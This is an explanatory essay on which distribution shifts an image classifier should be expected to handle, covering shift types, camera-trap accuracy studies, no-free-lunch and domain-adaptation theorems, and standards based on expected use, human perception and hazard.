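# Which distribution shifts an image classifier should be expected to handle, and what human perception has to do with it

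## Image classifiers, training data and distribution shift

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to a class from a fixed list, such as coyote, bobcat or rabbit. Ecologists use classifiers to sort photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and medical researchers use them to find tumours in pictures of tissue. Engineers make a classifier by fitting a program to example pictures that people have labelled. The pictures it is later given nearly always differ from those examples, for instance in lighting or scenery, and any such difference is a distribution shift. Some shifts barely affect its accuracy, while others severely reduce it. No classifier can withstand every shift, so someone has to choose which ones it must handle. One possible standard is human vision. People recognise a cow in fog, in a cartoon or on a beach, so perhaps a classifier should too.

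### What a classifier computes

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers giving the strength of red, green and blue at each point, or pixel. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a network that takes squares of 299 by 299 pixels, or about 268,000 numbers, and returns 16 probabilities, one for each of 15 animal classes and one for an empty frame. The probabilities add up to one, and the class with the highest is the program's answer. The network computes them in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, using weights that training changes, and passes the sums through a simple function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero.

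Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For classifiers this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, so a probability of 90% costs about 0.1 and a probability of 1% costs about 4.6. With n training pictures x₁ … xₙ and their labels y₁ … yₙ, the quantity to reduce is the average

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the network and ℓ the loss. A procedure called gradient descent takes a small batch of pictures, works out which small change to each weight would lower the average loss on them, makes that change and goes on to the next batch. As Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, explains, engineers would really like to minimise the expected loss over the whole population from which the examples came. They cannot compute that, so the average over the sample stands in for it. This population of images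 and labels is the training distribution, and nothing in the procedure refers to any other.

The usual test of a finished classifier has the same limit. Engineers hold back some of the labelled pictures during training and count how many the classifier gets right. This gives a fair estimate of accuracy on the training distribution but little information about accuracy on pictures from anywhere else. Beery and her colleagues measured the gap with pictures from 20 camera traps (cameras that fire when something warm or moving passes) in the American Southwest. They trained on ten of the cameras, then tested on other days at those ten and on nine cameras not used in training. Excluding empty frames, the error was 19.06% at the familiar cameras and 41.04% at the new ones. The region and species were the same and the overall mix of species was similar, so the researchers doubted that the mix explained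 the difference. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new cameras was still more than twice the error at familiar ones.

Accuracy can fall even on new pictures collected by the original method, according to the survey of earlier work in Modas (2022), *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*. However, a later study traced most of one well-known drop to a statistical bias in how the new set was assembled. Lyle adds that held-out testing cannot expose a shift that the developer did not foresee, such as a hospital replacing its scanner. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) concludes that a camera-trap model needs testing at unseen sites, rather than on a random share of the old pictures, before anyone relies on it.

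### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians describe a shift by which part of the population has changed. Let X be an image and Y its correct label. P(X) is how often each image turns up, P(Y) is how common each class is, P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the image, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of images within a class. The full distribution of images and labels can be written as P(X)·P(Y|X) or P(Y)·P(X|Y), and each of the three standard shifts changes one factor while the other stays fixed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the definitions in this form.

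Suppose a Swedish team trains a classifier on forest cameras, with its labels in British English, and a park in Wyoming installs it.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. In Wyoming the red foxes walk in front of sagebrush instead of spruce, and the park's cameras use a different flash. These differences change the pictures, but a given picture of a red fox would have the same correct label in both countries.

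Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Some animals become rarer and others more common, but each looks as it did before. This matters for unclear pictures. If wolves and large dogs are equally likely to produce a particular blurred night frame, the probability of "wolf" should be 50% where the two are equally common and 10% where dogs pass nine times as often. SpeciesNet, a classifier with more than 2,000 labels, crudely adjusts for such differences by filtering its predictions by the country where the picture was taken. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out that when every image has only one possible label, P(Y|X) does not change, so the same shift can also count as covariate shift.

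Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). In British usage, an "elk" is the animal Americans call a moose, but in Wyoming an elk is a different deer. The Swedish classifier was trained to label moose as "elk", so it can be wrong in Wyoming even when the moose is clearly visible, and improving its vision would not help. The textbook's example is the name for soft drinks, which varies across the United States.

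In practice the shifts occur together. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) took CLIP, a general-purpose model that matches images with text, and added a small component trained on wildlife pictures from the African savanna. The resulting model classified 84.77% of held-out African pictures correctly, but only 27.45% and 16.17% of the pictures in two test sets from the American Southwest. The drop cannot all be attributed to the scenery, because the list of animals also changed, from 46 classes to 16. A more informative comparison is with plain CLIP, which had none of the African training and scored 39.14% and 34.67% on the American test sets. Fitting the model more closely to the African pictures had made it worse on the American ones.

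The definition of covariate shift is also difficult to apply when the new population contains pictures that the old one never produces. The textbook remedy weights each training picture by its probability in the new population divided by its probability in the old one, so that pictures typical of the new population count for more. For a picture that the old population never produces, this weight is infinite. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) notes that the usual measures of change in P(Y|X) are likewise ill-defined where the old and new inputs do not overlap. If the Swedish cameras never photographed a cartoon fox, their data cannot settle whether a cartoon fox is a fox, so a person has to decide.

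The target distribution is the population of inputs on which a classifier's makers require it to be right. The textbook treats it as a fact about where the next pictures come from, which is more or less accurate for a classifier used in a park where the cameras are already on the trees. But when strangers will use a classifier on pictures nobody has listed in advance, its makers have to choose the target distribution.

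### The kinds of shift that researchers test

ImageNet is a curated set of labelled photographs that researchers commonly use to train and compare classifiers. The pictures come from many people and places, but Beery and colleagues note that human photographers favour well-lit, sharp pictures with the subject in the middle.

ImageNet-C consists of images from ImageNet's validation set, altered with four groups of corruptions (noise, blur, weather and digital effects) at five strengths each. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) say in *LAION-C* that it has long been the de facto standard for testing classifiers on out-of-distribution images.

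Out-of-distribution (OOD) means unlike the training distribution, so the term only has meaning relative to a particular training set. A blurred dog is OOD for a classifier trained on clean ImageNet photographs. Such an image is not unusual for a model trained on LAION, a huge collection scraped from the web, where Li and colleagues easily found pictures resembling the corrupted images in ImageNet-C. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, they found that LAION was about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from their own set of stranger distortions. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model's training data included similar images.

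Researchers have tested classifiers on many sorts of change, and most fall under one of these headings:

- Corruptions are synthetic degradations of a picture with adjustable strength, such as a photograph of a dog under a layer of artificial frost.
- New places and cameras keep the subject and change everything around it, as when a coyote walks past a camera that supplied no training pictures. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, list what varies from one camera trap to the next: illumination, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and how often each animal appears.
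- Unusual viewpoints include tilted pictures and extreme close-ups. An animal may stand so near a camera trap that the frame holds only part of its body.
- Drawings and other renditions replace the photograph altogether, for example with a cartoon cat for a classifier that has only had photographs of cats.
- Swapped textures keep an object's outline and change its surface: a cat's shape filled in with elephant hide.
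- Misleading backgrounds put an object where the training pictures seldom had it. Beery and her colleagues gave a commercial image tagger a picture of a cow on a beach, and its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no cow.
- Adversarial changes are alterations that someone computes in order to cause an error. In the common version the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the loss ℓ(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible while the size of δ stays below a limit ε. The result is typically a photograph that looks untouched to a person and gets the wrong label from the classifier. Modas cites attacks that need only one or a few pixels.
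- Images containing none of the classes have no right answer on the list. A camera trap that fires at branches moving in the wind returns a picture of branches, and according to *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021), up to 70% of the pictures at a site can come from triggers other than an animal.

The last heading differs from the others because the classifier needs an output besides the names of its classes. Beery and her colleagues included an "empty" class in their classifier. SpeciesNet gives a broader label, such as the genus or family, when its confidence in the species is low.

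Success on one kind of distribution shift is weak evidence of success on another. Modas reports that classifiers trained to cope with one type of distortion tend to do poorly on other types. Koh and colleagues point to models that withstand corruptions but fail on pictures from a different dataset, and to a training method that improved performance on a standard set of photographs but consistently reduced it on satellite images. Anyone who wants a classifier to handle both frost and new cameras should therefore specify and test for both.

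### Inductive bias and human perceptual priors

Whether a classifier handles a particular change depends partly on which rule it learned when several fit the training pictures. Suppose every cow in the training set stands in a green pasture. A rule based on the animal's shape and a rule based on the grass both fit those pictures perfectly, but they give different answers for a cow on a beach. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favor one rule over another when both fit the training data. It can come from the design of the network or from the learning procedure. Modas describes findings that convolutional networks, a common design for image work, rely more on the texture of objects than on their shape, and that vision transformers, a newer design, have a different inductive bias.

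People often also use "bias" to mean misleading patterns in the training pictures. Lyle gives the example that people tend to put the main subject in the centre of the frame, so a learning algorithm can learn that the corners do not matter. More varied pictures would fix this, but inductive bias would still determine what the algorithm learns wherever the pictures leave more than one possibility open.

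People have similar leanings. A human perceptual prior is a tendency of human vision, inborn or learned, to interpret images one way rather than another. One example is amodal completion, which makes someone looking at a dog behind a fence see a whole dog rather than separate strips. Li and colleagues cite research that found this ability in infants, and they designed one of their distortions, a clutter of overlapping squares, circles and stars, to test classifiers for it. They also cite evidence that people do not depend mainly on colour to recognise objects, which would explain why people still recognise a blue cow as a cow. A preference for judging objects by shape may be another prior.

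These tendencies matter for the target distribution because people supply the labels. A researcher who adds frost to a photograph of a dog and keeps the label "dog" assumes that the dog is still visible. That is a safe assumption for light frost, but it is false once the frost covers everything. The strength of a corruption can be adjusted, as can that of a rotation or an adversarial change. Modas remarks that training on rotations of up to 10 degrees may not prepare a classifier for larger ones, so the claim that a classifier "handles rotation" is not very informative without a maximum angle. Li and colleagues strengthened their changes until either people or a widely used vision model did no better than guessing. Shifts to new cameras or cartoons have no obvious scale, so developers can only describe how far from the training pictures they intend to go. Whoever commissions a classifier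 has to decide which of these shifts it must handle, and up to what strength.

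## Why no classifier can be right on every possible image

If a classifier could be right on every possible image, nobody would have to choose which shifts it should handle. Two separate arguments, which people often conflate, show that this is impossible. The first is that nearly every possible image is static with nothing in it to name, which would be a problem even for a perfect learner. The second is that labelled examples, however many a learner has, do not determine the correct labels of images it has not seen. This would be true even if every image showed a clear object.

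### Nearly all possible images are static

Many classifiers take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Such an image is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible levels. There are therefore 256^150,528 different images, or about 10^362,507, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

If a computer picks every number in an image at random, the image looks like static on an untuned television. In the lecture slides *Generative Models of Images*, Efros (2025) asks students to imagine sampling images this way and concludes that most images are noise. Calude and Lewis (2009) explain why in *Is There a Universal Image Generator?* by counting computer programs.

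The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. An all-grey image has low complexity, because the program only has to repeat one number 150,528 times. An image whose numbers follow no pattern has about the highest complexity possible, because the program has to list them all. Changing the programming language changes the length by only a limited number of bits, since a translator from one language to another is a program of fixed length. No procedure can compute the complexity of every image. Compressing an image gives an upper limit on its complexity, which a better compressor might lower.

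Stored in full, a 224 by 224 colour image takes n = 1,204,224 bits. To find out how many images have a program at least k bits shorter than that, count the programs. There is one program of length zero, there are two of length one, four of length two, and so on up to 2^(n−k) of length n − k. That makes fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs, and each outputs at most one image. Since there are 2^n images altogether, an image x picked uniformly at random satisfies

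P(K(x) ≤ n − k) ≤ 2^(1−k),

where K(x) is its Kolmogorov complexity. At most one image in 512 has a program even 10 bits shorter than the full file. For a saving of one per cent the limit is one image in 10^3,624, and for a saving of half it is one in 10^181,253. Photographs are far inside this minority: Calude and Lewis report that compressors commonly shrink natural images to about 40% of their size without losing any detail.

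Even one bright patch makes an image rare among all possible images. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers, and the chance that all of them fall in the upper half of their range in an image picked at random is one in 2^30,000. Fewer than one image in 10^9,026 has such a patch anywhere in the frame.

Describing images in some other way does not help, because the counting argument applies to any format. JPEG, the common photograph format, builds an image out of wave patterns and discards detail that people barely notice. When Calude and Lewis chose the strengths of those waves at random, they still got noise.

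A compressible image need not show anything; an all-grey image is highly compressible and shows nothing. Calude and Lewis smoothed random static into even regions with sharp edges, which is roughly how natural scenes look to a computer. They judged that a collection of such images would be hard to tell apart. Natural scenes have a characteristic balance of coarse and fine detail, but according to *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, images made to match only that balance do not look natural. No known formula picks out the recognisable images. Calude and Lewis argue that no program could generate exactly the images that people can tell apart, though their proof depends on their own proposed description of that set.

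The compressible images are also far too numerous for anyone to label. By the same count, up to 10^145,003 images could be compressed to 40% of their size.

Suppose someone scored classifiers by their accuracy over all possible images, counting each image equally. Static has no correct class on a list of animals, so the scorer could add the answer "none of these" and count it as correct for static (what a classifier should do with such inputs is a separate question). A program that gave this answer for every image would then score almost perfectly. If every recognisable picture can be compressed by at least one per cent, the program's accuracy would begin with more than 3,600 nines. Also naming every animal in every photograph would change only the digits after those. Accuracy over all of pixel space is therefore useless as a target. Counting every image equally would make sense only in a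 very different universe. *How Sensitive Is the Human Visual System to the Local Statistics* notes that white-noise images would be commonplace if every point in space were independent of all the others.

Some images that look nothing like static also have no correct label. A computer can turn a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog by changing one pixel value by one level at a time, in at most 38,384,640 steps. At some step the classifier has to stop labeling the image "cat", even though nobody can tell the images before and after that step apart, and nothing about cats or dogs determines which step it should be.

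### Labelled examples leave the other labels open

Now suppose that every image does have a correct label. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved what is now called the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely, for any two learning algorithms, the number of possible labellings on which the first makes fewer errors equals the number on which the second does. The theorem counts only errors on inputs outside the training set and weights every error equally. One of Wolpert's examples is cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on held-out data. Across all labellings, it has no advantage over "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that does worst.

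*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the problem with bowls of oatmeal, and the same example works for images. If an image has three pixels, each either black (0) or white (1), there are eight possible images, from 000 to 111. Each is a "cat" or a "dog", so there are 2^8 = 256 possible labellings. A learner sees six of the images with their labels, where 100 and 101 are cats and 000, 001, 010 and 011 are dogs, but it has not seen 110 or 111. Four of the 256 labellings agree with the six examples, one for each way of labelling the last two images.

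Learner A concludes that a cat is any image whose first pixel is white. Learner B also requires the second pixel to be black. Both rules fit all six examples.

| Correct labels for 110 and 111 | Accuracy of A, which guesses cat, cat | Accuracy of B, which guesses dog, dog |
|---|---|---|
| cat, cat | 100% | 0% |
| cat, dog | 50% | 50% |
| dog, cat | 50% | 50% |
| dog, dog | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

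Any other learner gets the same average. Whatever it guesses for 110, the guess is right under two of the four labellings and wrong under the other two, and the same is true for 111. Different labels on the six examples would also leave four possible labellings, so the average over all 256 labellings is 50% too. The argument does not depend on the number of images, so it also applies to 10^362,507 of them.

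The result depends on giving every labelling equal weight, and critics objected to this almost at once. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that equal weights amount to assuming that learning is impossible, since the label of the next image is a coin toss no matter how many examples came before. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) give the example of a sequence of one million 1s, after which the next number would still be as likely to be 0 as 1 under this assumption.

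Wolpert argued that anyone who uses an algorithm has to justify the belief that real problems suit it. He did not claim that all algorithms do equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must instead justify the equal weights. The result also depends on how one measures error. In an earlier working paper, Wolpert noted that under some other measures, such as squared error, certain algorithms have an advantage before any data arrive.

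A weaker statement, which needs no weights, is that for any learner that works from data alone, there is some problem on which it does badly and another learner does well. Every such learner must therefore have an inductive bias that suits it to some problems and not to others.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods use both data and a model, meaning a set of candidate rules that the engineer supplies. The mathematical guarantees for these methods are relative to that set. If the engineer allows only rules about a single pixel in the three-pixel case, the six examples are enough to single out learner A's rule, but only because the engineer has already excluded B's.

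### How far the structure of real data helps

Goldblum and colleagues argue that the no-free-lunch theorems have little bearing on real machine learning, because real labels, unlike random ones, follow simple patterns, and neural networks have an inductive bias towards simple rules.

They make the connection precise with a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Take n images and give each a random label from C classes. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has

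average loss ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) · (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c).

Here ln C is the loss from giving every class the same probability, K(p) is the length of the shortest program for the classifier, and c is a small constant. In words, a classifier can do noticeably better than guessing on random labels only if its shortest program is long compared with the number of images.

The proof uses the classifier to compress the labels. Someone who has the images and the classifier can record the labels in a code that uses few bits for a label to which the classifier gave high probability and many bits for one to which it gave low probability. The full description of the labels is this code plus the classifier's program. By the counting argument used above for images, random labels almost never have a description much shorter than the plain list. So if the classifier makes the code much shorter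 than that list, its program must be long enough to roughly make up the difference.

Listing the labels of 50,000 pictures in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. A classifier whose program is a tenth as long as that list can lower its average loss on random labels by only about a tenth. A much longer program could store the labels, and Goldblum and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which a convolutional network fit randomly labelled images.

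They then tried the compression on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. They trained small convolutional networks whose weights could be stored in few bits, then added up the sizes of the encoded labels, the compressed weights and about 2.5 kilobytes of software. For both collections, the total was well below the size of the plain list of labels. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much, so the researchers could reject with extremely high confidence the hypothesis that the labels were random.

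The evidence is convincing, but few people would have expected cat labels to be scattered at random over photographs. Ruling out random labels still leaves many structured labellings. The researchers say they cannot be sure the pattern holds for all datasets.

More surprisingly, they found that a small network performed well when trained on images without the spatial structure that convolutional networks are built to use. They made these images from tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turning each row into an image with one pixel for each column. A mathematical bound based on the network's compressed size accounted for most of its accuracy.

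They also questioned the common belief that small and large datasets need different learners. GoogLeNet, a fairly small network, scored 93.8% on CIFAR-10 and 69.8% on ImageNet, while a larger vision transformer scored 72.0% on CIFAR-10 and 81.1% on ImageNet. A weighted mixture of the two, with a penalty for relying on the transformer, matched the better network on both datasets, scoring 93.9% and 81.1%. It did less well on CIFAR-100, where it scored 72.0% against GoogLeNet's 75.2%. One learner can apparently handle quite different datasets, at least after training on each.

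None of this evidence concerns distribution shift. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between problems that a learner cannot learn and test images outside the training distribution, and their reply is about unlearnable problems. A preference for simple rules helps with a shift only if the simplest rule that fits the training images is also the one people want applied to the new images.

In the three-pixel case, simplicity favours learner A, whose rule uses one pixel instead of two. Photographs are harder, because a rule about a cat's outline and a rule about its fur could both be fairly simple and both fit the training data. Efros has a slide headed "ImageNet Recognition is just Texture Recognition", referring to work by Gatys and colleagues. That claim is probably too strong, but to the extent that texture is enough to get ImageNet's labels right, training on those labels doesn't require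 a network to use shape. The outline and fur rules give different answers for a cat's outline filled with elephant hide, and the training photographs include no such images.

Kolmogorov complexity does not reliably break the tie. The length of a rule can vary by up to a constant depending on the programming language. Calude and Lewis point out that this constant becomes insignificant for very large objects, but it could easily be larger than the difference in length between two short rules. If the texture rule were shorter in every language anyone might use, we would have a reason to expect networks to learn it, but that would not make "elephant" the correct label for the picture.

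The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1954, arguing that past observations always fit several patterns that continue in different ways. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the no-free-lunch theorems cover all these continuations, including those nobody would take seriously.

### Unlabelled pictures from the new setting

Perhaps pictures from the place where the classifier will work could settle the question. The park in Wyoming could send the Swedish team thousands of photographs from its own cameras without labelling any of them. Researchers call the attempt to carry a classifier over to a new population in this way domain adaptation. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, investigated when it can work. Their learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled examples from the target distribution.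 They considered three assumptions:

- Covariate shift: images keep their correct labels.
- Similar images: take any two classifiers from the set that the learner is choosing among. They disagree with each other about as often on one population as on the other.
- A good joint classifier: some classifier in that set has a low error on both populations.

Earlier work had shown that similarity of the images and the existence of a good joint classifier are together enough. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either condition. If a learner can rely only on covariate shift and one of these conditions, then for any number of examples there is a case in which, with probability at least one half, it misclassifies at least half of the target distribution.

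Their simplest example uses closely spaced points on a line instead of images. The training examples are the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the target distribution consists of the even-numbered points, all labeled 1. Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both populations, so none changes its label. The two populations are also very similar by the measure above, because their points alternate. Yet the classifier that does best on the training points is wrong on nearly all the target points.

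A better learning algorithm could not avoid this, because it would have received exactly the same data if the even-numbered points had label 0. Whatever it predicts, its error rates on those points under the two possible labellings add up to 100%, so under one of them it is wrong at least half the time. This is the three-pixel argument again, but with only two labellings instead of an average over all of them.

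As with the points on the line, hardly any photograph turns up in both populations, because two cameras will practically never produce the same 150,528 numbers. Ben-David and colleagues remark that when the possible inputs greatly outnumber the samples, almost any labels are consistent with covariate shift. The learner therefore gains very little from assuming that a given image keeps its label. It needs another assumption that connects the labels of new images with the labels of different, older ones.

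The textbook remedy is to weight the training pictures to resemble the new population, but this doesn't solve the problem and can do serious harm. In another example from the paper, the training points cover a whole line. All have label 1 except those in a narrow band near the right-hand end, and the target distribution is the short tip beyond the band. The learner can only choose a cut-off, with label 1 to its left and label 0 to its right. The best cut-off for the training points comes just before the band, so the tip gets label 0. A learner that gives more weight to the training points in the tip will label the tip 1. If the target labels are 1, weighting reduces the error from 100% to almost nothing. If the labels in the tip have changed to 0, weighting raises it by as much. The learner has the same data in both cases, so it cannot determine whether to use the weights.

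In *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) list further impossibility theorems from 2012 and 2019. In one of the 2012 papers, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner proved that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled, which makes them much cheaper to collect.

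All these theorems are about worst cases. Nobody expects Wyoming's foxes and wolves to alternate from one brightness level to the next, and Ben-David and colleagues say that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. Their 2010 theorems also assume that the learner has no labelled examples from the target distribution, so they would no longer apply if the park's staff labelled a few hundred of their own pictures. Redko and colleagues list some hardness results for learners that do have such examples, but those concern how much data the learner needs or how hard certain quantities are to estimate, and none is an impossibility result.

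But they could do so only because they know which pictures they care about. A team whose classifier will be used by strangers has no such collection to label, and it cannot label pictures from everywhere. For each kind of change it wants the classifier to handle, the team must either supply labelled examples or assume that the old labels still apply. Either way, it must first choose a target distribution, and it needs a standard for choosing, such as what people can recognise or what the classifier's users will photograph.

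## Choosing the standard that decides which shifts count

Whatever standard a team uses to choose its target distribution, the result has to be a requirement that somebody can check. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, provide a form for such requirements. They argue that calling a classifier "robust" means little until someone specifies what must stay stable and what is allowed to change. A complete requirement also gives the range of changes and how much movement is acceptable. In symbols:

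for every m in D, d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α.

Here T is what must stay stable, such as accuracy, and M is what changes, such as the density of fog. D is the range of densities that count, and do(M = m) means setting the fog to density m and leaving everything else alone. d measures how far T moves, and α is the tolerance. A complete requirement would be "Accuracy on stop signs falls by at most two percentage points in any fog with more than 100 metres of visibility", which specifies the range and tolerance that "The classifier handles fog" leaves out.

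The choice of T is not obvious. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 signs right in clear air and 90 right in fog. Its accuracy is stable, but in fog it may misclassify ten signs it got right in clear air and correctly classify the ten it got wrong. Freiesleben and Grote therefore distinguish between keeping a classifier's performance stable and keeping its individual predictions stable. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* goes further, arguing that the usual practice of measuring robustness by accuracy has no theoretical justification.

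Most of the disagreement, though, is about D. Freiesleben and Grote leave the choice to the user. They say only that it depends on the context, and that a universal range makes little sense because every classifier fails somewhere. D can be chosen in at least four ways: by expected use, by human judgement, by hazard, or by whether the cause of the label stays the same.

### Expected use

Under the expected-use standard, a condition counts in proportion to how often the classifier will meet it. If p(s) is the share of pictures taken in condition s, and e(s) is the error rate in that condition, the quantity to reduce is

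Σ p(s)·e(s).

Suppose a car's camera sees 95% of road signs in clear weather, 4.9% in fog and 0.1% with stickers on them, and the classifier's error rates on these are 1%, 5% and 50%. The overall error is about 1.25%. Eliminating every error on stickered signs would lower it to about 1.2%, whereas halving the clear-weather errors would lower it to about 0.77%. A team following this standard would work on clear weather first, then fog. It would probably ignore stickers and certainly ignore cartoons of road signs.

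This standard is attractive because it covers the errors people will actually experience, and a team can find them by checking the conditions where the classifier will be used. Freiesleben and Grote mention a classifier for diabetic eye disease that matched certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study at clinics in Thailand, it could not grade many of the pictures because the lighting was poor. Some trial photographs from those clinics would probably have exposed the problem.

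But the frequencies may be unknown, and the classifier itself can change them. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a hospital that uses a COVID-19 classifier to help decide which patients to treat first. People who distrust algorithms may go elsewhere, so the hospital's patients would differ from those the classifier was trained for. The team can collect new pictures and retrain, but the retrained classifier may change people's behaviour again.

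Rough estimates are often good enough. In the road-sign example, stickers would contribute little to the overall error even if they were twice as common as estimated. Relying on rough estimates works for a car maker, which can record what its cameras see, but it doesn't help the makers of a phone app that strangers will point at anything they like.

### Human judgement

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose that if a change to a picture does not affect people's decisions about it, it should not affect the classifier's decisions either. Applying this standard does not require forecasting future pictures. They reason that because these classifiers take over tasks people normally do, such as driving, they should perform at least as well as people. Earlier requirements mostly covered changes too small for people to notice, but real weather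 changes a picture a great deal. Hu and colleagues show eight altered pictures of cars that people recognise easily. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, failed on three of them.

Under this standard, fog counts only if drivers can still make out the sign, and a cartoon fox counts if people call it a fox. A classifier does not have to tell apart two species that look identical to everyone. Researchers can find these limits by experiment, as Hu and colleagues did with about 2,000 participants.

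The best argument for using human perception as the standard is that people can label the shifted images as well as set the limit on which shifts count. A person who recognises a fox in both a photograph and a cartoon can confirm that the label "fox" still applies, which cannot be determined from unlabelled pictures alone.

Chollet (2019) makes a more general case for limiting requirements to what matters to people. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. The scope has to be limited because, by the no-free-lunch theorems, no system can be good at every possible problem. Lange (2020), summarising Chollet in *On "On the Measure of Intelligence" by F. Chollet (2019)*, writes that human intelligence suits human problems and would do worse at problems found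 on Mars. Definitions of intelligence are therefore valid only within a human frame of reference, and researchers should openly accept this.

Chollet's own test, a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, uses an explicit list of assumptions meant to be close to those people are born with. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) explains that he needs this list, which includes elementary geometry and number, to compare machines with people. Someone writing requirements for an image classifier could similarly list the human tendencies they rely on, such as seeing a whole dog behind a fence.

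This supports choosing tasks that people care about, but it does not show that a classifier must tolerate exactly as much fog as a driver can. The scope could also be too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Similarly, a classifier could pass a test on eight distortions of car pictures without matching human vision in general.

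A more practical objection is that people differ in what they can tell apart. Reginato and Brandl (2026) report in *Integrating deep learning, biological hierarchies, and high-resolution imagery* that there are more than 3,000 species of tiny bottom-dwelling fishes, and that classifying them depends almost exclusively on a few experts. If ordinary swimmers set the standard, a classifier could confuse most of these species and still pass. The obvious reply is to let the people whose work the classifier will take over set the standard, such as drivers for road signs, dermatologists for moles and the few experts for these fishes.

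The standard concerns a classifier's answers, so the classifier need not reach them the way people do. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained. They measured three known differences between human and machine vision, and none of them alone could explain how well the networks did across corruptions, sketches and other tests. A network made more human-like on one of these measures therefore still has to be tested on the shifts that count.

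Human judgement also doesn't show which errors matter. People can recognise both a child's drawing of a stop sign and a real stop sign half hidden by a branch, but a car that misses the sign is likely to get somebody killed only if the sign is real.

### Hazard

Hu and colleagues tried to deal with this by choosing their distortions using CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 ways in which a computer vision system can run into trouble. They kept the 954 entries that could affect a single image. Of 50 effects available in two software collections, 45 matched something on the list. They then dropped effects without a continuous range of strengths and kept one effect per danger, which left eight. But because 45 of the 50 effects matched, the list did little to separate serious dangers from minor ones.

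The hazard standard does so by weighting errors by the harm they cause. If h(s) is the average harm from an error in condition s, the quantity to reduce becomes

Σ p(s)·e(s)·h(s).

In the road-sign example, stickers caused about 4% of all errors. If an error on a stickered sign did 100 times as much harm as any other, perhaps because someone had put the stickers at a busy junction to cause a crash, those errors would account for about 80% of the harm. Common conditions can also be left out if errors in them do almost no harm.

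Attackers complicate the formula because they look for conditions in which the classifier fails, which makes the frequency p(s) depend on the classifier. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that researchers should begin with what a real attacker wants, knows and can do. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to keep it watchable but can crop it or film it off a television. Someone sneaking past a face-recognition camera can wear any disguise that doesn't make the guards suspicious. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show it anything.

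Much of the research at the time assumed a more restricted attacker, who receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would have to make undetectable changes and found no compelling example. Researchers often cited attacks on stop signs, but a person who wants self-driving cars to crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some people wear shirts with road signs printed on them.

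A classifier cannot recognise a missing stop sign, so the car needs another way to handle that case. A hazard analysis may place this requirement on another part of the system, which is an advantage over asking only what the classifier can recognise.

Defending against attacks can also make a classifier worse at everything else. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison between an undefended classifier and one trained to resist small changes. The defended classifier was the better choice only if attackers using that method would be present at least 7.1% of the time. To see where such a figure comes from, let the defence add Δ₁ to the error on ordinary pictures and remove Δ₂ from the error under attack. If a share a of the pictures come from attackers, the two classifiers make equally many errors when

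(1 − a)·Δ₁ = a·Δ₂, so a = Δ₁ / (Δ₁ + Δ₂).

A break-even share of 7.1% means the defence removes about 13 percentage points of error under attack for each point it adds on ordinary pictures. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If errors under attack were ten times as harmful, the break-even share would fall to about 0.8%.

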